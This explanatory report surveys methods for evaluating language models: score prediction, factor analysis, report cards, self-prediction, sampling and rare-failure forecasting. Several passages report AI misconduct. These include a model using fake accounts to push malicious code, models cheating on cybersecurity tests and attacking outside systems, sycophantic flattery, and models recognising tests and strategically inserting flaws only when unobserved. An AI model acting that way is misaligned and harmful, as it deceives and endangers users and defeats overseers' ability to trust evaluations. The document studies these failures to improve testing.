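The two *u*s belong to the model and the two *v*s to the benchmark. Finally, the program converts the result back to a percentage. It describes each model with three numbers, the two *u*s and the offset.

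### How large the errors are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the remaining scores, with a median error of 4.6 points. On a typical benchmark, the completed table ordered 84% of pairs of models correctly, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

Predicting the scores of a model newer than those in the table is harder. One test covered 27 models from the period between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, the predictions used only some of its own scores and the scores of models released before it. The typical error was 9.2 points with one score from the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

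The last figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because the calculation counts the scores the program already had as predictions with no error. If a model has 30 scores and the program starts with ten of them, the median error over all 30 is close to the lower quartile of the errors on the 20 it had to predict. This affects the figure for five scores much less. The test also includes no models from 2026.

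Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. They chose two difficult academic exams (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam), the broader exam MMLU-Pro, a rating for competitive programming and a set of visual puzzles. These five gave a median error of 3.9 points, and five cheaper benchmarks gave 4.6. But they chose both sets using the same table they were predicting, so the errors in predicting a new model's scores may well be larger.

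An error of four or five points is acceptable for cutting thirty candidates to ten, but much too large for choosing among the leaders, which are often within a point or two of one another.

The errors also varied about fortyfold from model to model. Weaker models and models that don't reason at length before answering were harder to predict. Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose scores most resembled the target's. The method is therefore least reliable for an unusual model, such as Yew, which is strong at code. To address this, they estimate how reliable each prediction is. The 20% of predictions rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points.

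### One ability or several?

Psychologists have long asked whether people's scores on many different tests reflect one ability or several. They use *factor analysis*, which works backwards from the correlations between tests. It assumes that each score, once all tests are on the same scale, has a shared part and a part peculiar to that test:

score on test j = λⱼ × factor + unique part

The *loading* λⱼ measures how strongly test *j* depends on the shared factor. If the tests' unique parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose that across many models the correlation is 0.72 between reading and coding, 0.45 between reading and mathematics, and 0.40 between coding and mathematics. Loadings of 0.9 for reading, 0.8 for coding and 0.5 for mathematics fit all three. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that comes from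 the factor, which is 81% for reading but only 25% for mathematics. The other two tests contain no information about the remaining 75% of the variation in mathematics.

Many studies of language models find one dominant factor or component.

| Tests | Models | Share of variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| 23 cybersecurity tasks | 10 | 95% |
| 5 general benchmarks | 19 | 90% |
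| 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis | 96 | 79% |
| 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis | 156 | 75% |

The first row comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), the second from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the third from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), and the fourth from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Zhu counts the same model at different levels of reasoning effort separately. The two highest figures come from the two smallest groups of models, where a few very unequal models could be enough to produce them.

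Other studies find that scores depend on more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but scores on them depended mainly on different factors.

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. One of the rules that Maimon and colleagues used keeps any factor that explains more variance than an average test. With 60 models and 44 tests, random scores would produce well over eight such factors. Zhu used a stricter rule, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those in random tables of the same size, and found one factor. However, Maimon and colleagues found that their factors stayed much the same when they changed the tasks or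 the models, which wouldn't happen if the factors were random patterns.

The two views are compatible if there is one broad ability with smaller, more specific ones beneath it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark was the best at predicting held-back answers, though only narrowly. Some questions were still related in ways that none of the six could explain.

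Similar tests can also disagree even when there is a dominant factor. In the cybersecurity audit, two benchmarks tested how well models rate the severity of software flaws, but Kendall's tau between their rankings of the ten models was only 0.29. It was 0.24 for two tests of identifying attackers. Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in scoring. On another task, the scoring software could read only two of the model Gemma 4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and the official method ignored the other 998, so Gemma 4 scored 100%. It would have scored 0.2% if unreadable answers had counted as wrong. With a standard set-up that could read its answers, it scored 70.9%.

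### Composite indexes

A composite index, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes another, which uses 38 benchmarks to estimate the abilities of 179 models on a single scale. If most of the variation in scores comes from one factor, such a number should predict a model's results on tests outside the index.

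Zhu tested this on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work or tool use, predicting a model's score on each from its average score on the other 11 benchmarks in the set. These predictions explained 77% of the variance in scores on the four benchmarks combined. Describing each model with three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was fairly consistent when using the simple statistical methods that worked best, but it disappeared with more flexible methods.

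A summary that explains 77% of the variance in scores still has a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an error of that size moves a model with an average score about 17 places on a list of 96.

An index is also less informative about models released at the same time. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so an index can separate this year's models from last year's. But a buyer usually compares models from the same few months, for which differences between benchmarks matter more. Adjusting for release date reduced the dominant factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 models the true reduction could be between zero and more than 30 percentage points. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in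 large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern with model size on an older leaderboard. Zhu reports that the average correlation between scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for size.

Two models with the same index can have different strengths. Maimon and colleagues give the example of two models with nearly equal Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, whose profiles across the eight factors differed substantially. Some of what an index leaves out also depends on which company made the model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis for Epoch AI that reduced benchmark scores to general ability plus this company-dependent remainder. Its title calls the remainder "claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

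### Safety scores and particular failures

General ability predicts safety scores poorly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between strictness and truthfulness was 0.01, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests does not help predict whether it tells the truth.

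Models that did well on two of the benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, tended to do badly on another that tests whether it answers harmless ones, with correlations of about −0.7. Desai and colleagues found the same conflict with a different set of tests. If an average safety score includes more tests of refusal than of over-refusal, a developer can therefore raise it by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

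Short tests can still replace long ones within a single safety benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each question *j* a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a model's level on the benchmark is θ, its chance of a safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question as the model's opponent. The amount a tester learns from one answer is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. The tester learns only a twenty-fifth as much from a question the model has a 99% chance of passing. An adaptive test therefore estimates the model's level after each answer and picks the most informative question for that level. On three of the benchmarks, about ten such questions predicted the full score with errors 18% to 34% smaller than ten random questions,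 and cost at least 97% less than the full benchmark.

But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a benchmark doesn't become a better guide to safety in use just because its scores are easy to predict. The same applies to every method that predicts averages. Someone might correctly predict from Ash's results elsewhere that it would complete 88 of the housing office's 100 account tasks, but they couldn't tell from that prediction that three of the other 12 would end with a stranger getting a tenant's file.

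### Report cards

A written description can include failures that a score doesn't show. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write such descriptions of other language models. Claude read a model's answers to 40 questions on one topic, eight at a time. After each batch, it drafted notes on the model's strengths and weaknesses and added them to a report card, merging old notes with new ones if the card got too long. The finished card listed about ten skills, with a few sentences on each.

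According to one summary, Llama 3 8B struggled with counting combinations. On a question the summary's writer hadn't seen, the model had to count the ways to draw three cards of different suits from a pack. It multiplied 13 × 12 × 11 to get 1,716, but the right answer is 8,788.

Yang and colleagues tested the cards in two main ways. To test *specificity*, they gave another language model, the guesser, two models' cards and both models' answers to three new questions. The guesser had to match the answers to the cards, with a 50% chance of being right by luck. For comparison, it did the same task with four sample answers from each model in place of that model's card. A third method used no descriptions and matched the better set of answers to the model with the higher score on the whole topic.

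| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Knowing only which model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven academic subjects, average | 69% | 63% | 67% |
| Accepting changes to its goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Correcting Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | not tested |

On the academic subjects, the cards did better than the samples and used about half as many words. But they did only about two percentage points better than a method based on which model was stronger, though that method also had an answer key for marking the new questions. So most of what helped the guesser in a card was probably information about how strong the model was overall.

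On the two safety topics the cards clearly helped, but a few sample answers helped much more. This is partly because some models have favourite phrases, such as "As an AI language model", that make their answers easy to recognise, and the instructions for writing cards discouraged notes on style. When Yang and colleagues removed the models' explanations and left only their final choices, the cards did better than the sample answers. A card can therefore be a better guide to what a model will choose, although sample answers better show how it will sound.

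The second test, *faithfulness*, measured whether the cards gave a fair picture of each model's ability. A language model compared the cards two at a time and chose the more capable model, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings. These card-based ratings were closer to ratings based on the models' real answers than either Arena's general ratings or ratings based on a few sample answers were. For subjects with an answer key, though, a plain percentage score would pass this test almost perfectly, so a card can pass by conveying how often the model was right, even if its details about particular skills are wrong.

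How much a card conveys also depends on which model reads it. On four of the academic subjects, Llama 3.1 405B guessed correctly 70% to 84% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B managed 43% to 49%, no better than chance.

Eighteen volunteers rated the cards above four out of five on average for relevance, informativeness and clarity. But they saw each question and the model's answer alongside the part of the card that another model had picked as relevant, so they were judging whether the card fitted an answer they could already see. That is much easier than predicting the answer from the card.

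In the later paper *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one language model acts as a scientist and invents tasks to test another. Software groups similar tasks, and the scientist model writes a report on each group, highlighting surprising successes and failures. These reports can cover abilities that no existing benchmark tests, but their coverage depends on which tasks the scientist model invents. The paper recommends using the reports alongside existing tests.

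### Asking the system about itself

The easiest way to get a description of a model's behaviour is to ask the model itself, for example whether it would lie under pressure or abandon a right answer when a user objects.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying, cheating on tasks and breaking rules while working as an agent. Each evaluation covers many situations, such as different exam subjects in the evaluation of giving way to users. There, the researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in each subject after the user objected. They then asked the model to estimate those rates and correlated its estimates with the measured rates. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning.

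A model's answers about itself could correlate with its behaviour even if they contain no information specific to itself, because they might be true of AI systems in general. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked whether other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour.

| What the model was shown | Its answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
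|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models were given only a description, their accounts of themselves had almost no predictive value. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. With the exact questions, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Predicting a model's behaviour from the average measured behaviour of the other models, without asking it anything, gave a correlation of 0.53.

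Giving models a record of their own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, a different model, reached 0.28 with the same record, so the useful information was in the record rather than in any private knowledge the models had of themselves.

The models' predictions were also biased in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. On one test of dangerous behaviour under pressure, they almost always predicted that they would do nothing wrong, and their estimates were on average 42 percentage points below the true rate.

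Larger models weren't clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation was 0.02 higher for the most advanced models than for the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Training four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict it, but only for the kind of question in the training data. The training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

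These results don't rule out all self-knowledge. After allowing for the average behaviour of other models, a model's answers about itself still weakly predicted its behaviour when it had seen the exact questions (a partial correlation of 0.12). The study also left out cases where a model behaved almost identically in every situation, because correlation isn't meaningful when behaviour barely varies. The results therefore don't count cases where a model correctly said it would never do something.

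Other researchers ask models to name a specific quirk instead of estimating rates. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report behaviours they have learned. A model succeeds if at least one of five predictions would prepare a reader to recognise the behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares the most specific claim in a model's answer with the model's known behaviour. Knowing how AI assistants generally behave wouldn't help a model name a quirk that few others share, so naming one would be better evidence of self-knowledge than giving a correct rate. An auditor can treat such an answer as a lead to check, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

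### What each summary is good for

| Summary | What it predicts | For which inputs | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few benchmark scores | Average scores on other benchmarks, to within about five points | Tests that many other models have taken | Running about five benchmarks, plus a table of other models' scores |
| A report card | Overall level on a topic and, less reliably, typical mistakes | Questions like the ones its writer saw | About 40 answers and a capable model to write it |
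| A self-description | How AI assistants tend to behave, and that only weakly | Any situation that someone can describe | A few questions |

The scores would help the housing office most at the start, when it could discard weak candidates without running them, since public results exist for most models on sale. The office couldn't use them to predict how well a model would handle its tenants' letters, because no other model has a score for those. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included a benchmark in their table only if it had results from at least eight models. To meet that standard, the office would have to test eight systems on its letters, and by then it could choose one of the eight without a prediction.

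A report card could cover the letters, since it needs only a set of answers to them. But a clerk can read 40 answers in an afternoon and would notice things the writer of the card might leave out. The card makes more sense when people can't see the answers, perhaps because the letters are confidential, or when there are thousands to read.

A self-description can cover situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. In those cases, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model instead, or asking about AI agents in general, which avoids most of the flattery found in self-descriptions. Neither substitute helps much in choosing between two similar systems, because either one would lead the office to expect the same behaviour from both.

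## What does free sampling add, and what can it still miss?

Reading a system's outputs is the most direct alternative to a summary. On two safety topics, a few sample answers helped a reader recognise a model better than a report card did. With free sampling, the evaluator can also choose the questions and base new ones on earlier answers.

### Kinds of failure, severity and follow-up questions

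Ash sent three tenants' files to strangers in 100 account tasks. Suppose the housing office reads those three transcripts and notices that each tenant shared a surname with another tenant, which was true in only five of the 100 tasks. The office writes 100 new tasks about tenants with shared surnames, and Ash leaks a file in 60 of them. The office would have needed about 2,000 random tasks to get that many shared surnames. It then adds the tenant's account number to each request, and the leaks stop. The office could not have learned what goes wrong, or how to prevent it, from Ash's score of 88.

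Questions chosen in this way no longer measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. Ash's 60% applies only to shared surnames, so the office has to multiply it by 5%, their share of real tasks, to get back to 3%. An evaluator who skips this step will overestimate how often every system fails.

Reading also shows how serious a failure is. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the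 model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Transcripts can also reveal that a model succeeded by cheating. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. Each model tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for answers, while the Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment. Asking the models about their behaviour was unreliable, since they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the software it used to read the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

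### Testing by hand

Many people already test models this way, usually without much of a plan. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about the practice, which they call vibe-testing, and found that 82% had done it. The most common methods were trying tasks from one's own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. 92% said they judged answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by fit with the way they work, and an answer key measures only correctness.

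Most of the volunteers (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Their impressions may have been wrong, so this doesn't prove that the benchmarks were inaccurate. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all used AI tools every day, so they can't represent ordinary users.

Itzhak and colleagues also studied 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They concluded that users adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. To test whether this can change which model wins, they automated both steps for 200 programming problems. A language model rewrote each problem to suit one of four imaginary users, and other language models judged the answers from that user's point of view. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against the older GPT-4o.

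| Imaginary user | Original problems | Rewritten for this user | Rewritten without personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 94% | 8% |
| Intermediate | 16% | 77% | 19% |
| Researcher | 63% | 97% | 70% |
| Advanced | 88% | 82% | 95% |

For the two less experienced users, the winning model changed when the request included their circumstances. Rewording alone had little effect. But no real beginners took part, so the experiment can't show that people who test by hand choose the model that suits them best.

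Hand testing also uses very few samples. If model A gives the better answer to 60% of a user's tasks, model B will win most of five comparisons about 32% of the time, and most of 25 comparisons about 15% of the time. A benchmark with thousands of questions can measure differences in accuracy too small to notice by reading outputs. Reading outputs is more useful for finding which failures are worth measuring.

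### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good metrics or its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests of the new version's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some experts who had spent time talking to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

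OpenAI released the update anyway, finishing on 25 April. It turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had added as a training signal. These thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can favour agreeable answers. As with the experimental version of Llama 4, more votes of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem.

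Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing either, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, but with free sampling a tester can improvise one in minutes, for instance by describing an obviously bad plan and seeing whether the model praises it.

OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision and has promised to block releases on testers' judgment even when the metrics look good. One case is weak evidence for that policy, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. But following up a vague doubt with a few dozen targeted questions is much easier than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

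### What a clean record rules out

Even someone who reads every output can't see a failure that never occurs in the sample. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

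p ≈ 3/n

After *n* clean trials, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Finding no failures in 10,000 samples, more than most people would ever read, doesn't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

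Birch leaked nothing in 100 account tasks, but under the rule its leak rate could still be as high as 3%, the rate the office measured for Ash. If the two systems were equally prone to leaks, all three leaks in their 200 tasks would have come from Ash about one time in eight. The office has some reason to think Birch is safer, but it would need more tasks to be confident.

### Forecasting from near-failures

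A test with no failures may still contain near-failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near-failures to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than anyone can test.

A model may refuse a harmful request nearly every time and comply once in a million tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. For one specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the answer to appear. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory suggests that the top score often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to these ten scores and extend it to larger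 numbers of requests.

On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. In the invented example below, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase.

| Requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
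|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But according to the forecast, a million requests would probably include at least one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

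Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test set sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low, which understates the risk. They never forecast for more than a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, and they always drew the test requests and later requests from the same source. The forecast doesn't account for people who change their requests as they learn what works.

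Forecasting was much harder with real users' requests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took chatbot users' prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

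Random error usually makes these forecasts too high, so it doesn't explain why a forecast comes out too low. The top scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack some rare and risky kind of request. If one request in 10,000 is of that kind, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about 100. If a model's scores on common requests reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no one can forecast the rare scores well from common requests alone.

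Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small part that stands for the test and a large part that stands for later use, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the large part from the small one. To discourage the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they let a request influence this training only when that would lower the risk score for that request. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was about threefold. The method can do little about rare kinds of request if the large set lacks them too.

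### Searching for rare behaviour

An evaluator can also work towards a rare behaviour in steps. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 makes a model write an absurdly long answer. The evaluator tries 100 random prompts, keeps the ten with the longest answers, and varies them to make 100 new prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of those ten. Each repeat of this step covers roughly the most extreme tenth of the previous set. If 20 of the 100 prompts produce absurdly long answers after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The search takes about 400 prompts, while an evaluator using random prompts would need 5,000 to expect a single case.

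Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs a measure of how close each answer came to the limit. Length provides that measure, but a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent sends a file to a stranger, doesn't. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from random numbers and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

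Sometimes the evaluator already knows that a behaviour occurs and wants typical examples to see what form it takes. The easy way to get them is to instruct the model to misbehave, but it may then misbehave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for a range of behaviours, including profanity, with frequencies from one in ten responses to one in 100,000. The researchers collected a billion responses from a small model to get enough genuine examples for comparison. Examples produced by instructing the model stayed unrepresentative even when the researchers put more effort into choosing the instructions. Training the model on genuine examples caught up only after about a million runs of the model. No method they tried produced representative examples with little computation.

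### Inputs nobody thinks of

All these methods start from a set of inputs, and they miss failures on other kinds of input. For example, AISI once set up a cybersecurity task that was, by mistake, impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage. An evaluator who wrote only solvable tasks might never have seen this behaviour.

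The way people use a system can also change after the evaluator has chosen the questions. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery that is a minor annoyance in a reply about computer code can do harm when somebody asks whether to stop taking their medicine.

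An office with a file of real letters can estimate how many future letters will be of kinds not in the file. I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items seen. If the housing office sorts 200 letters into kinds and 14 kinds appear only once, about 7% of future letters will be of kinds missing from the file. The rule doesn't identify those kinds. Like the 3/n rule, it assumes a random sample of real use, so neither rule works for invented questions.

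### When a system can recognise a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Santos-Grueiro's proof that behavioural tests can't single out an aligned system drops this assumption and makes three others:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in a finite number of situations.
- Systems may act on signs that they are in a test.
- Two systems with different aims exist that behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

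In every tested situation, the two systems are equally likely to choose any given action, so they are equally likely to produce any given record of the tests. No analysis of the records can therefore tell the systems apart, however many times the same tests are repeated.

Every real evaluation is finite, and models can clearly pick up signs of a test. The theorem relies mostly on the assumption that two matching systems exist, which is close to assuming the conclusion. That assumption is easy to satisfy if any conceivable system counts, including one that behaves perfectly until a set date. The theorem shows that such systems are possible, but not how likely training is to produce one. Scientists still learn from experiments even though finite evidence fits more than one theory in every science.

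Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than universal, and accepts that behavioural tests are useful for finding failures. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training to make a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when a prompt openly signalled a test and behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

How much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use depends on how well it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro derives the limit

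difference ≤ √(2I)

where I is the information, in nats, that the situation gives the system about whether it is in a test. If a system can guess correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02, and the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time, the limit is about 62 points. More realistic tests therefore help, but a limit of 20 points is little comfort when one failure in a million would be a disaster.

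In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) calculate how informative 1,000 clean tests are if a misaligned system plans ahead. In their example, a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and its developer rejects it if it inserts a security flaw in any test. A misaligned assistant that can't tell tests from use must insert flaws at the same rate *p* in both. It gains from flaws only if it passes every test, so it chooses *p* = 1/1,001, which maximises p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

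| A misaligned assistant that … | Chance it passes 1,000 tests | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| inserts flaws 1% of the time, whatever happens | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| plans ahead but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% |
| plans ahead and always recognises tests | 100% | 50% |

Tests that the assistant can't recognise are still useful. They catch a planning assistant 63% of the time, and one that passes inserts only about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. If the assistant always recognises tests, passing them is no evidence that it won't insert flaws in use.

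Recognising real use only some of the time can be just as bad. Suppose real use occasionally includes something no test could contain, such as a payment that really goes through. An assistant that behaves well until it sees such a sign would pass every test, so adding more tests wouldn't help.

These calculations, which Kovařík and colleagues present as basic illustrations, assume a misaligned system that plans competently and whose goals concern only what happens in use. Results for a real system that reacts to signs of a test only occasionally would fall between the rows of the table.

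### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's recognition that it is or may be undergoing a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

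The choice of conversations can change the ranking in such a study, because all the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The choice of question also matters, since one that revealed test recognition in one model could work little better than chance on another. A model that recognises tests when asked may also never mention being tested unless asked, or may mention it and behave no differently.

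Other figures come from what models do without being asked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

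The 96% means that evaluators can rarely assume the model mistook a test for real use. It doesn't measure how well the model tells tests from real work. If the model were equally suspicious of real jobs, its suspicion would carry no information about which setting it was in and, by Santos-Grueiro's formula, could not make it behave differently in the two.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal computation to try to measure whether suspecting a test affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a belief that the situation was a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how those choices changed. The model might have behaved better than usual to pass, or worse because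 it thought nothing in the test was real, and these possibilities have opposite implications for its safety.

Evaluators already treat models' ability to recognise tests as a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside organisation declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

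In the dispute over Mythos 5's fake accounts, Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour under test, so more results of the same kind can't settle the dispute, but evidence from real use or from inside the model might.

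The housing office can give a system real letters and have a clerk check each reply before it goes out, which leaves the system few signs that it is being tested. AISI lacks this advantage because it can't do the same for a cyberattack.

### What a summary inherits and what it adds

A coarse summary has all three of these limits because it is calculated from a sample of outputs. Two systems that behave identically under test get the same transcripts and the same score. A summary also discards the information readers would need to judge how serious each limit is.

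| Limit | Inherited from the sample | Added by the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | None appeared in the trials | Near-failures and, often, the number of trials are missing |
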